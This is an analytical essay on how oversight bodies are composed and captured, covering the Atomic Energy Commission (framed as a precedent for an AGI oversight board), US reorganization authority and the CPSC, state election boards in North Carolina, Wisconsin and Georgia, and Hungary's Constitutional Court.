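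The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the nearest American precedent for an AGI oversight board, because its five civilian members ran a state monopoly over a new and dangerous technology. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold leading posts in atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected, and Congress chose civilian control instead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. At the start of 1947 the commission took over the laboratories, factories and weapons from the army.

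The president nominated the commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. He could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he kept the final decision on how many weapons to make. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives supervised the commission.

The Act called for staggered five-year terms, but only after a two-year trial period, at the end of which all the first commissioners' terms would expire together. That date fell in the summer of 1948, a few months before a presidential election that Republicans expected to win. They controlled Congress and did not want Truman to fill the long terms. Congress extended all five commissioners' terms to 1950. This delayed the staggered terms, along with any protection they offered, and left the choice to the next president, who turned out to be Truman again.

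A second statute, passed in 1954, created the Atomic Energy Commission's main problem. It allowed private companies to build and own reactors under license, and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and policing its safety. By the early 1970s the conflict between these two roles was hard to ignore. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission had done far too little to consider environmental damage from reactors. In safety hearings that began the next year, some scientists from its own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work.

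Several groups wanted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), for different reasons. Critics of nuclear power wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth. Utilities hoped that a separate regulator would issue licenses faster. Richard Nixon wanted one agency to direct research on all forms of energy, and in June 1973 he proposed building it around the AEC's laboratories. The Arab oil embargo that October made the proposal urgent. Chet Holifield, one of nuclear power's longest-standing supporters in Congress, managed it in the House.

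The president could not have abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) by reorganization plan, because the authority to submit such plans had lapsed in 1973. Gerald Ford was the only president between Hoover and Carter who never held it. Congress instead passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which Ford signed in October 1974, and the AEC ceased to exist on January 19, 1975. Its research, production and weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had a single head. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members served staggered five-year terms and could be removed only for cause. No more than three could belong to the same party.

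The abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission is easy to distinguish from an attempt to escape its composition rules. People who disagreed about nuclear power had identified the same defect in the commission, one that did not depend on who its members were. Nixon had appointed every commissioner serving in 1974, so there was no hostile majority to remove. Congress also rebuilt the protections for independence in safety regulation, where independence mattered most to the critics.

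The change had good motives, but it was not neutral. The weapons program and the national laboratories, which had been under a board, now answered to one official whom the president could dismiss. Ford also filled all five seats on the new regulatory commission at once, with first terms of one to five years. One sitting commissioner, William Anders, became its chairman, while the AEC's last chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved to the State Department. If Nixon had faced five commissioners chosen by a Democrat, the same statute would have removed all of them. A transitional rule that moved sitting members to the successor body for the rest of their terms would have allowed the reform without giving the president a new set of appointments.

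### How the authority ended

Congress revived reorganization authority for Jimmy Carter in 1977, but a plan could no longer abolish an independent regulatory commission, an enforcement function or a program that Congress had set up by statute. Carter submitted the last plan in 1980, which gave the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more power after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The Supreme Court then struck down the legislative veto, on which the bargain rested. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the government had suspended the deportation of an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, and the House of Representatives had vetoed the suspension. The Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties by the vote of one house, because both houses must pass a measure and present it to the president. Under that reasoning, a veto by two houses without presentment was also unconstitutional,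 so neither the 1939 nor the 1949 procedure could return.

In 1984 Congress ratified the plans already in force, in case anyone challenged them, and rewrote the procedure. A plan now needed a joint resolution of approval, passed by both houses and signed by the president. If Congress did nothing, the plan failed. Nobody used the new procedure in the roughly two months before it expired at the end of the year.

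The 1984 procedure required a president to win majorities in both houses, whereas previously Congress had only to raise no objection. It still had a large advantage over an ordinary bill because it limited debate and amendments. In today's Senate, a measure would therefore need only 51 votes instead of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Senators recognized this in 2018, when a committee considering whether to revive the power for Donald Trump adopted an amendment requiring a three-fifths vote unless at least five senators from each party sponsored the resolution. The bill never reached the floor.

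### The attempt to revive it

In February 2025 Representative James Comer and Senator Mike Lee introduced the Reorganizing Government Act, which would have renewed the president's reorganization authority until the end of 2026. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer and Senator Lee Introduce Bill* (2025) presents it as a way to guarantee an up-or-down vote on Trump's plans. Although guaranteeing a vote did not require new powers over commissions, the bill would also have removed the ban on abolishing or merging independent regulatory agencies, along with the bans on abolishing enforcement functions and whole departments. Under the bill, a plan could not increase the number of federal employees or total spending.

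Connolly (2025), then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, said that Republicans had "finally admitted" that the president had no legal power to delete agencies himself. This was a fair inference from the bill. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* also accepts that a president cannot fundamentally reorganize the executive branch against an act of Congress, though he may abolish an office he created.

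The committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 20 in March 2025 and formally reported it to the House in January 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 1295*. It had not received a floor vote as of June, and the Senate version was still in committee in July. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, a few days after the renewed authority would have expired. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill.

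### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The administration also asked Congress to absorb the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets safety standards for household goods and orders recalls. No party may hold more than three of its five seats, and until 2026 the law clearly forbade removing members except for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On May 8, 2025, the White House told two of the three Democratic commissioners at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) by email that it had terminated their positions. The third got no email, but the agency stopped him from working, according to the National Consumers League (2026), a consumer group that opposed the firings. Three weeks later, the CPSC's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025) endorsed a plan to move the agency's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where an assistant secretary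 would replace the commission. The request described "significant opportunities" in the merger, but made the transfer conditional on legislation. The plan would cut funding from $151 million to $135 million and staff from 534 to 459.

By July, the National Consumers League (2025) was describing that request as rescinded, but HHS's budget still included the transfer. A federal judge had ordered the three Democrats' return, but the Supreme Court suspended the order that month. One of the two remaining Republicans left in August. Just before he did, they delegated the commission's powers to the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, who then ran the agency alone.

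Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the April 2026 request included the merger again, with the same admission that it needed a statute. Congress had kept the commission's funding at almost $151 million. The law bars the chairman from submitting a budget request without the commission's prior approval, but no functioning commission remained to approve this one.

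The merger has not happened. The House appropriations bill for 2027 funds the CPSC as an independent agency at $142 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Financial Services and General Government Summary*. Two new commissioners took office in August and September 2026 and restored the quorum, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Both are Republicans, as is Feldman. With the other two seats empty, the commission complies with its party limit.

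Two other boards faced similar proposals in 2025. The White House asked Congress to close the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. According to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*, the White House objected in its budget that the board recommended policies it had no power to enforce. That is a strange objection, since an investigative body can criticize regulators more freely when it isn't a regulator itself. The House also voted to fold the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, into the SEC, as part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in the bill.

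### Whether abolition is harder than firing

A common argument holds that abolition should worry people less than firing, because the president can fire members alone but needs Congress to abolish their commission. The CPSC's history supports this. The administration removed two commissioners with an email, but Congress has not moved the agency into HHS despite two annual requests. This evidence is imperfect, because the administration had less reason to push for abolition once it controlled the commission. The agency's remaining leaders did not need a merger to withdraw four proposed safety rules in August 2025, including one on table saws that the CPSC had estimated would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year.

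The argument also depends on Congress keeping its power. Truman ended the Maritime Commission in 1950 without either house voting for his plan. *Humphrey's Executor* then restricted his power to fire members of regulatory commissions, so abolition was legally easier. The Supreme Court's ruling against the FTC's removal protection in June 2026 has made firing easier, but Congress could also make abolition easier by reviving the authority Truman used without its exemptions.

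A government can also move much of an agency's work without abolishing the agency. According to a Congressional Research Service legal note, agencies have some discretion over their structure if they follow their statutes and the conditions on their funding. The hard cases are those where so much of an agency is removed that its statute may have nothing left to govern. The CPSC's 2027 budget request kept its staff at 459, the number proposed in the merger plan, although Congress had not cut its funding. This suggests that the staff reduction went ahead without the merger.

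Courts have so far given few clear answers. In *Trump v. AFGE* (July 2025), the Supreme Court let the administration continue planning mass layoffs and reorganizations under an executive order. It thought the order was probably lawful but took no view on any agency's plan. Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York*, it let the Education Department proceed with dismissing about 1,400 employees while a lawsuit continued, and the majority gave no reasons. Both orders were interim, but they mattered a great deal in practice because staff may have found other jobs by the time a court issues a final judgment. In November 2025, the department agreed to have other departments run several of its programs while it kept formal responsibility for them.

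A commission is somewhat better protected against this kind of transfer, because its rules and orders need its members' votes. HHS could lend inspectors to the CPSC or run its computers, but it could not issue a safety standard in the commission's name. The National Consumers League (2026) warned in May that if HHS tried to copy the commission's work under its own powers, companies could challenge the results in court. But this protection is weak if the president can choose the members, because they can agree to hand over most of the work.

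At the US Institute of Peace, which Congress created to study and prevent conflict, firing board members led directly to a transfer of property. In March 2025 the administration removed most of the board. The three remaining members, government officials who held seats because of their jobs, installed a new president, and the institute's headquarters passed to the government's property agency. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. In May a district judge held the removals unlawful and the transfer void, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June.

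Abolition by statute adds permanence. A later president can fill the CPSC's two empty seats with Democrats, and under the new removal ruling could probably fire the three Republicans as well. If Congress had replaced the commission with an assistant secretary, that president could appoint someone else to the job but would need another statute to restore the five seats, the staggered terms or the party limit.

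## State legislatures and election boards in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Georgia

A state legislature can rewrite the law on its own boards, much as Congress can with federal commissions. North Carolina's has done this to the State Board of Elections, which supervises voting and certifies results. The governor traditionally appointed five members from both parties, an arrangement that a dissent in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Stein v. Berger* (2025) traces to 1901. In modern practice, three came from the governor's party. Since December 2016, the Republican-controlled legislature has passed six laws on the board's composition and put one constitutional amendment to the voters.

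| Version | Size | Who appoints | Control if members vote by party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 | Governor | Governor's party, 3–2 | Legislature replaces it |
| December 2016 law | 8 | Governor four, legislature four | Tie, 4–4 | Trial judges strike it down, March 2017 |
| April 2017 law | 8 | Governor, from two party lists | Tie, 4–4 | State Supreme Court strikes it down, January 2018 |
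| Early 2018 law | 9 | Governor, with a ninth member from neither party | The ninth member decides | Trial judges strike it down, October 2018 |
| November 2018 amendment | 8 | Legislature | Tie, 4–4 | Voters reject it |
| December 2018 law | 5 | Governor | Governor's party, 3–2 | In force until April 30, 2025 |
| 2023 law | 8 | Legislature | Tie, 4–4 | Trial judges block it before it takes effect |
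| December 2024 law | 5 | State auditor | Auditor's party, 3–2 | In force since May 1, 2025 |

### The even split

In November 2016 North Carolina's Republican governor, Pat McCrory, lost to Roy Cooper, a Democrat, by about 10,000 votes. McCrory conceded on December 5. Legislators came to Raleigh the following week for a special session on hurricane relief, then called a second one and merged the elections board with the state ethics commission. McCrory signed the law on December 16, two weeks before Cooper took office.

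Cooper could have given his party three of five seats under the old law, but under the new one each party would have four of eight. A decision needs five votes on a board of eight, so neither party could act alone. Restructuring a board into an even split therefore takes control from the party that was about to have it, without the other party needing to win a majority, even though the split looks generous to both sides.

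Which party gains from a tie depends on what happens by default. The 2017 version kept the existing executive director in her job until 2019, and Cooper's appointees could not have replaced her without a Republican vote. Under the 2023 version, a tie over a county's early-voting plan could have left it with a single early-voting site. That default would matter most in large counties, which tend to vote Democratic.

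Cooper refused to appoint anyone under the 2017 law while he challenged it, so the board had no members from June 2017 until March 2018. The state Supreme Court ruled for him in *Cooper v. Berger* in January 2018, 4–3 along party lines. The legislature then added a ninth member from outside the two main parties, whom the governor would choose from the other eight members' nominees. This design was better because the ninth member could break ties, but the governor still had no majority of his own, and a trial panel struck it down in October.

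The judges let the nine members stay through the November election, then dissolved the board on December 28, while it was investigating absentee-ballot fraud in a congressional race. The state again had no board until the five-member board returned at the end of January 2019. In February its three Democrats and two Republicans voted unanimously to rerun the congressional election. The vote is a single example of a board with a partisan majority agreeing on a difficult decision when the evidence was strong.

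The legislature had meanwhile tried to put the eight-member board in the constitution, where the governor could not easily challenge it in court. All five living former governors opposed the amendment, including McCrory, who had signed the first law splitting the board evenly between the parties. In November 2018, 61.6% of voters rejected the amendment.

### The auditor's board

Republicans tried again in 2023 to create an evenly split board, after a Democratic representative switched parties and gave them enough votes to override vetoes in both chambers. Under the law, the legislature would have appointed all eight members, and in some circumstances its leaders could have named the chair and the executive director. A three-judge trial panel blocked the law before it took effect.

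In November 2024 Josh Stein, a Democrat, won the election to succeed Cooper. Republicans lost enough House seats to end their veto-proof majority in January, but their candidate for state auditor, Dave Boliek, beat the Democratic incumbent. The outgoing legislature then added election provisions to a hurricane recovery bill and overrode Cooper's veto in December. The law repealed the 2023 design and restored a five-member state board, but gave the auditor the power to appoint its members. The auditor would also choose the chairs of the county boards, a power the governor had used to give his party a majority on each one.

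The auditor's main job is to check state agencies' accounts and legal compliance. No earlier change since 2016 had moved the appointments to another elected executive. The new law added no seats and kept the three-to-two split between the parties. Cooper had appointed the sitting members to four-year terms in 2023, but the law ended those terms on April 30, 2025, so Boliek did not have to wait for vacancies.

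On April 23, 2025, a trial panel struck down the transfer by two votes to one, according to Carolina Journal's *Three-judge panel rules for Gov. Stein in legal battle*. On April 30, the Court of Appeals suspended that ruling without giving reasons. All three appellate judges were Republicans, according to Carolina Journal's *Boliek, lawmakers defend elections board shift in NC Appeals Court briefs*. Boliek named his board on May 1.

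North Carolina's five-member election board went from a 3–2 Democratic majority to a 3–2 Republican one when a single seat changed party. Carolina Journal's *Judge reissues original order in NC election board case* lists the members before and after. Democrats Jeff Carmon and Siobhan Millen and Republican Stacy Eggers kept their seats. Republicans Francis De Luca and Robert Rucho replaced Alan Hirsch, a Democrat, and Kevin Lewis, a Republican.

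### How much control the governor needs

The test in these cases comes from *McCrory v. Berger* (2016), in which a Republican governor challenged the legislature's appointment of members to three environmental commissions with executive power. The state constitution requires the governor to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed". The North Carolina Supreme Court reasoned that he can do this only if he has enough control over the bodies that execute the laws. To assess that control, the court examined his power to appoint the members, supervise their daily work and remove them.

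*Cooper v. Berger* applied the test to the evenly split board. Governor Cooper would have formally appointed all eight members, but half had to come from the Republicans' list and he could not remove members over policy disagreements. The majority held that this left him unable to get a board that shared his priorities.

The test protects the governor's authority, and it protects the board's partisan balance only when the two coincide. An even split is suspect because it denies the governor a majority, even if it is fair to the parties. A law that let him fill all five seats with Democrats would satisfy the test more easily. The test also gives members no claim of their own when a new law cuts short their terms, so members whom the governor would be glad to lose would need a different legal argument.

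The 2024 law exploited another gap. *McCrory* and *Cooper* both dealt with power moving from the governor towards the legislature, and left open what would happen if it moved to another elected executive. North Carolina has ten elected executives, together called the Council of State, including the governor, the auditor and the attorney general. The constitution lets the legislature prescribe many of their duties.

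Carolina Journal's *Appeals Court takes on NC elections board appointments dispute* reports that Matthew Tilley, representing the legislative leaders, called the choice among these officers a policy decision for the legislature unless the constitution assigns the duty to one of them. Eric Fletcher, representing Stein, replied that this theory would let lawmakers give control of elections to the agriculture commissioner tomorrow, or move it again whenever voters picked an auditor from the wrong party.

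Fletcher's second point is the stronger one. An agriculture commissioner running elections would be odd, but voters could at least judge the result. If the legislature can move that power after every election, voters don't know what job they are filling. Justice Anita Earls made the same argument in her 2025 dissent, saying that voters had elected Stein and Boliek to particular jobs and the legislature changed those jobs after the election.

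Justice Richard Dietz, a Republican, wrote the most useful opinion in the 2025 case. He thought the question was much closer than either side admitted. He rejected the trial panel's view that only the governor must see that laws are faithfully executed, because it would cast doubt on the labor commissioner's elevator inspections. But he didn't think the legislature's choice was unlimited. The constitution requires the legislature to group executive functions by major purpose as far as practicable, so he would have asked whether elections fit the auditor's core work. Running elections honestly requires checking for irregularities, which is an auditor's skill, but an auditor normally checks whether other officials' agencies obey the law rather than running them.

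Dietz also criticized the Court of Appeals for changing the existing situation with an interim order, which is meant to preserve it. But by the time the Supreme Court acted in late May, Boliek's appointees were at work and hiring staff, and Dietz thought it was too late to reverse course. The court voted five to two to leave the transfer in place, with both Democrats dissenting. The majority said it was not deciding the constitutional question, but it also said the trial panel had misread the precedents. This interim decision let the new board run the 2025 municipal elections and the 2026 midterms.

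On September 16, 2026, in the latest ruling on the merits, the Court of Appeals upheld the law by two votes to one, again along party lines. The majority argued that any Council of State member could do the job because "policy preferences have no role in the administration of election laws" (Saksa, 2026, *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers' scheme to maintain GOP control*, a report for the left-leaning outlet Democracy Docket). That is hard to reconcile with the board's record, since the law leaves it real choices about where people can vote early and which ballots to count, and its members often split along party lines on them.

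Stein has appealed to the state Supreme Court, Fowler reported on October 22 in *NC Gov. Hauls Election Board Appointment Fight To Top Court* (2026). Earls won reelection in November, but Democrats still hold only two of the court's seven seats, according to WHQR's *Anita Earls reelected to state Supreme Court* (2026).

### What the new majority has done

Within days of taking office in May 2025, the new majority replaced the executive director, Karen Brinson Bell, with Sam Hayes, who had been the House speaker's general counsel. Saksa reports that the majority has since twice refused an early-voting site at the country's largest historically Black university.

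The board's most disputed decision came in September 2026, when it told counties to reject any mail ballot whose inner envelope the voter had not sealed, even if the outer one was closed. The voter then has to start again. The board had first tried to make this a formal rule, but objections from Stein and others delayed the rule, which now needs the legislature's approval. The board issued it as guidance instead, again on a party-line vote. WFAE's *Lawsuit seeks to block new NC mail-in ballot processes* (2026) quotes Eggers' defense that the voter's experience "will not change".

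A coalition of left-leaning groups sued, but in October a federal judge declined to block the guidance, finding that sealing an envelope is not a burden. WFAE's *Gov. Stein encourages in-person voting, citing 'rejection rate' for mail-in ballots* (2026) reports an estimate by the advocacy group Common Cause that counties were rejecting about 3% of mail ballots, twice the 2022 rate. The estimate covers 27 of the 100 counties and relies partly on volunteer monitors. Nobody has shown how many of the rejections resulted from the new guidance.

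The old board divided along party lines too. In January 2025 its three Democrats outvoted the two Republicans to refuse hearings on complaints against county officials, who had counted early votes from people who died before Election Day. An administrative judge later ruled that the board should have held the hearings. Moving one seat from one party to the other changed which party won the close votes on a board that was already partisan.

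### Wisconsin's two commissions

Wisconsin had tried to keep parties off its elections board altogether. In 2007 its legislature voted almost unanimously to create a Government Accountability Board of six former judges to oversee elections, ethics and campaign finance. A panel of appeals judges proposed candidates, the governor chose among them and the Senate confirmed the governor's choices.

The board later helped investigate whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with outside groups during the 2011 and 2012 recall elections. The state Supreme Court ended the investigation in July 2015. That December Walker signed a law abolishing the board, and two new commissions took over its work in June 2016. One of them, the Elections Commission, has six members, three from each party. The two parties' legislative leaders choose four directly, and the governor picks the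 other two from lists those leaders supply.

Republicans said that the board's staff had become partisan and answered to nobody. They had some evidence that it was poorly run, because a 2014 state audit had found serious delays in its work, including checks for voters with felony convictions. But better management didn't require giving the seats to party nominees, and the governor who helped abolish the board had had his campaign investigated by it.

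The Wisconsin Elections Commission needs four votes to act, so a tie leaves things as they are. This rule has helped each party at different times. In December 2019 the commission split evenly over a judge's order to remove about 200,000 voters who might have moved, and their names stayed on the rolls for the time being, as Democrats wanted. In 2023 Republican senators wanted to reject the commission's administrator, Meagan Wolfe. The three Republican commissioners voted to reappoint her, but the three Democrats abstained, so the Senate had no valid nomination to vote down. In February 2025 the state Supreme Court held unanimously that she could stay in office without being reappointed, although her term had expired.

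### Georgia's new chair

In Georgia, the legislature changed how one seat on the five-member State Election Board is filled. Until 2021 the elected secretary of state chaired the board, while each chamber of the legislature and each of the two main parties chose one member. A law signed on March 25, 2021 took away the secretary's vote and let the legislature elect the chair, who must not have taken part in party politics in the previous two years. If the post falls vacant while the legislature is out of session, the governor appoints a temporary chair. The law raised the number of voting members chosen by the legislature from two to three. It also let the board suspend county election officials and put someone else in charge.

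The secretary, Brad Raffensperger, was a Republican, so this was a dispute within the party. In January 2021 he had refused Donald Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat in Georgia. Supporters of the law said that the official who runs elections should not chair the board that reviews how they are run. They also complained that Raffensperger had mailed absentee-ballot applications to every active voter in 2020. The first argument is sound, but it would have been just as sound ten years earlier, and legislators acted on it less than three months after Raffensperger's refusal.

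The board reviewed the elections office in Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, but decided against a takeover in 2023. In 2024 a majority allied with Trump passed several late rule changes by three votes to two, including one that required poll workers to count ballots by hand. The members chosen by the two legislative chambers and the Republican Party voted for the hand count, and the chair, John Fervier, voted against it. Raffensperger also opposed it, so it would probably have passed under the old composition too. In June 2025 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down four of the board's new rules, including the hand count, because the board had exceeded its authority.

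### The stated reasons and the calendar

North Carolina's legislative leaders defended the even split on the grounds that no party should be able to run elections alone, but their record is hard to reconcile with that reason. Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship from 2013 to 2016 and left the governor's majority on the board in place. They moved to end it only in the weeks after McCrory's defeat. The bipartisan argument is respectable, and the 2023 law would have bound a Republican governor as well as a Democratic one. In 2024, however, they replaced the even split with a five-member board appointed entirely by a Republican official, who could give his own party three seats.

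The timing of North Carolina's 2024 law had more to do with the votes to override a veto, which Republicans would lose in January, than with the governorship, which Democrats already held. Wisconsin's Republicans also acted shortly before a handover. In December 2018, after Governor Scott Walker lost to Tony Evers, they gave legislative leaders more seats on the board of the state's economic development agency and barred Evers from choosing its head until the following September. Such laws are hard to undo because the incoming governor can veto new bills but can't repeal existing laws alone.

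North Carolina is in another lame-duck period. Democrats won at least 71 of the 120 House seats on November 3, 2026, and Republicans kept a projected 26–24 majority in the Senate, according to National Law Review's *Old North State Report* (2026). WFAE's *NC legislature has a lame-duck session next week* (2026) notes that Republicans have used sessions after earlier defeats to take powers from Democrats. This session could run until December 18. Henderson (2026), in *Lame Duck Session*, calculates that House Republicans are one vote short of overriding a veto if every member attends. From January, neither party will be able to change the board's composition without votes from the other, so the appointments will probably stay with Boliek until at least the 2028 elections unless the state Supreme Court rules for Stein.

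## Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010 to 2013

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's conservative party, Fidesz, and its small partner, the Christian Democrats, won more than two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, helped by a disproportionate election system. The alliance could now change the constitution by itself, whereas North Carolina's legislators had to contend with a governor, the courts and, in 2018, the voters. By April 2013, the alliance had chosen a majority of the judges on the Constitutional Court without dismissing any. It also remade the media, budget and data-protection authorities in these years, but the Court mattered most because it could annul the laws involved.

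### The rules they inherited

A constitutional amendment created the Court in 1989, during the negotiated end of communist rule. Its eleven judges served nine-year terms and could be re-elected once. Anyone could ask it to review a law, even one that did not affect them, so nearly every important statute came before it. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, describes the Court as the strongest counterweight to the executive for two decades.

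Parliament elected the judges by a two-thirds majority, but it could vote only on candidates from a nominating committee. Each parliamentary group had one member on the committee, regardless of its size. A government with a huge majority in parliament therefore had no such majority on the committee, and it had to agree on a candidate with the opposition before parliament could vote.

Szente counts only two or three judges in the Court's history who were candidates of all the parties. Most were one side's candidates whom the other side found acceptable, so they were not necessarily neutral. The veto mainly kept out unqualified or extreme candidates. The bargaining was also difficult, which may be why two of the eleven seats were empty when the new government took office.

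### The changes in order

The alliance began by amending the constitution in June 2010 to give each parliamentary group seats on the nominating committee in proportion to its size. The alliance could now nominate judges alone as well as elect them. President László Sólyom, who had been the Court's first president, vetoed the amendment, but parliament passed it again unchanged, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Comments on the Response of the Hungarian Government* (2012). The alliance then filled the two empty seats with István Stumpf, a minister in Orbán's first government, and Mihály Bihari, a former Socialist member of parliament who had already served one term on the Court.

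Judges from the old system still held nine of the eleven seats. That October the Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments. The government submitted an amendment to restrict the Court's powers the same day, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *New Rules on the Constitutional Court* (2012). Under the amendment, the Court could annul budget and tax laws only if they violated the right to life and human dignity, data protection, freedom of thought and religion, or rights tied to citizenship. The list leaves out property, the right a tax law is most likely to affect. The restriction took effect long before the alliance had a majority on the Court, and the judges still annulled a second version of the severance tax in May 2011. They accepted only a third version, which reached back no further than the start of the tax year.

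In 2011 the alliance added four seats to the Court by amending the constitution it was about to replace. Szente thinks it acted before the new constitution because the existing judges would otherwise have decided several sensitive cases and elected their own president for another three years. The official explanation was workload, because individuals would soon be able to bring complaints about the decisions of ordinary courts. That was a real new task, but the same reforms abolished everyone's right to challenge a law, which had brought in about 1,600 petitions a year, according to Spuller's *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*. Somin's test for American proposals also applies here, since a government worried only about workload could have added the seats and let the opposition help choose the judges.

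Parliament also began choosing the Court's president, whom the judges had chosen before. Terms went from nine years to twelve, and judges could no longer seek re-election. The ban on re-election was a clear improvement, since a judge who hopes for a second term has a reason to please parliament. The longer term mostly helped the judges the alliance had chosen. Péter Kovács served nine years, from 2005 to 2014, while four of the judges elected in 2011 stayed until 2023. The magazine Hungarian Conservative reports that the governing coalition's nominees then took all four seats, and that the opposition's only candidate failed in committee.

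Another new provision lets judges stay in office after their terms expire until parliament elects successors. A party that loses power but still holds just over a third of the seats can therefore keep its judges in office by refusing to vote for anyone else.

The last large change came in March 2013, when the Fourth Amendment to the new constitution repealed the Court's rulings from before 2012 and barred it from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. The amendment also put into the constitution several measures that the Court had rejected, including powers to punish people for sleeping in public places.

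### When control changed hands

The number of judges who count as the government's depends on the definition. The table gives the count under two definitions, based on Szente's list of judges and the dates they joined or left.

| Date | Judges in office | Elected under the old nomination rule | Elected under the new rule | Nominated by the right under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
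| Summer 2010 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| September 2011 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| April 2013 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| November 2014 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 12 |

The alliance filled five seats in 2011, including one that an older judge had vacated in late 2010. Its appointees then held seven of the fifteen seats, one short of a majority. In February 2013 László Salamon took Bihari's seat, which left the count unchanged. In April Imre Juhász replaced András Holló, whom the left had nominated, and the alliance's appointees gained a majority of eight.

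Within weeks, the Court lost two frequent opponents of the government, Bihari and Holló, and gained two reliable supporters, Salamon and Juhász. In Szente's data, Bihari sided with the government in 25% of divided cases and Holló in 22%, compared with 90% for Salamon and 82% for Juhász.

The extra seats brought control of the Court forward by about a year and a half. If the Court had stayed at eleven and the same judges had left on the same dates, the new judges would have held four seats in April 2013. They would not have reached a majority of six until the autumn of 2014, when three more judges from the old system left. Under the old nomination rule, however, the opposition could have vetoed every new judge, so enlarging the Court would not have given the alliance this majority.

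### Why two thirds was not enough

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a human rights organization of European states), later observed that safeguards requiring a two-thirds vote become "inefficient" when a ruling coalition holds two-thirds of the seats. In 2010 the alliance could elect any judge it liked once the nomination reached the full parliament. The cross-party committee was the only remaining obstacle, because a group's vote there did not depend on how many seats it held.

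The committee had a weakness of its own. Its rules were in a constitution that two thirds of parliament could amend, so the alliance could repeal the one rule that restrained it. (It also repealed, by two thirds, a requirement that four fifths of parliament agree on how to prepare a new constitution.)

The old rule had survived an earlier two-thirds majority. In a reply to critics in the European Parliament, the Government of Hungary (2013) accused them of double standards, pointing out that a Socialist and liberal coalition had also held two thirds of the seats from 1994 to 1998. But that coalition did not change the nominating committee, so it still needed the opposition to choose judges. For twenty years the committee's survival depended partly on the restraint of those who could have abolished it, much as the size of the US Supreme Court in 1937 depended on the restraint of those who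 could have changed it.

Szente's figures also suggest that the committee affected which conservatives reached the Court. By September 2011 the right had nominated ten of the fifteen judges, yet the Court kept ruling against the government. Three of the ten had needed the opposition's consent. These three supported the government in 36%, 43% and 78% of the divided cases they heard, an average of about 53%. The average for the eight judges in the new majority of 2013 was 81%. Three judges are too few to prove much, and the two groups did not hear exactly the same cases, but the gap is what one would expect if the opposition's veto kept out the government's firmest supporters.

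Fidesz also kept its supermajority because, PACE says, election reforms turned its victories into two-thirds majorities at every election from 2014. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) notes that the opposition party Tisza won a two-thirds majority instead in April 2026. That gave Tisza the same power over the constitution.

### Two studies of the rulings

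In 2015 the Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee tested whether the new judges had changed the Court's decisions. Their *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* covers 23 decisions from 2011 to 2014 on subjects such as elections, churches, the media and the courts. They counted a decision as against the government if the Court annulled any part of a law, and as favorable if it left the law intact.

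None of the ten decisions before the new majority formed in April 2013 favored the government, but ten of the thirteen afterwards did. If timing had made no difference, the chance of all ten favorable decisions coming after the change would be about 1 in 4,000.

That calculation can't correct for how the organizations chose the cases. They picked decisions they considered politically important, and they were public critics of the government who expected this result. The later cases also involved different laws, which the Court tested against a constitution that the alliance had just amended. One of the ten favorable decisions was the Court's refusal to review the substance of the Fourth Amendment. The amendment itself prohibited such a review, so the old judges might have ruled the same way. Without that case, the later figure is nine of twelve.

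The dissents are better evidence, because they show longer-serving and newer judges disagreeing about the same law at the same time. When the Court struck down a lower retirement age for ordinary judges in 2012, seven of the fifteen judges dissented, and one more vote would have upheld the law. Most of the judges elected under the new rule wrote dissents in the government's favor before April 2013 and seldom needed to afterwards.

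Szente, a law professor, chose his cases by a fixed rule instead. He took all 37 decisions of the full Court between mid-2010 and 2014 that reviewed a measure of the new parliamentary majority and divided the judges. He scored each judge's position as 1 if it favored the government and 0 if it did not. István Balsai, who went straight from parliament to the Court, had the highest average, 0.97. András Bragyova, a nominee of the left, had the lowest, 0.03. The four judges from the left opposed the government about 85% of the time.

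Leaving out unanimous decisions could exaggerate the division, so Szente recalculated the scores with them included. There were only nine in the period. Bragyova's score rose to 0.15 and Balsai's hardly changed.

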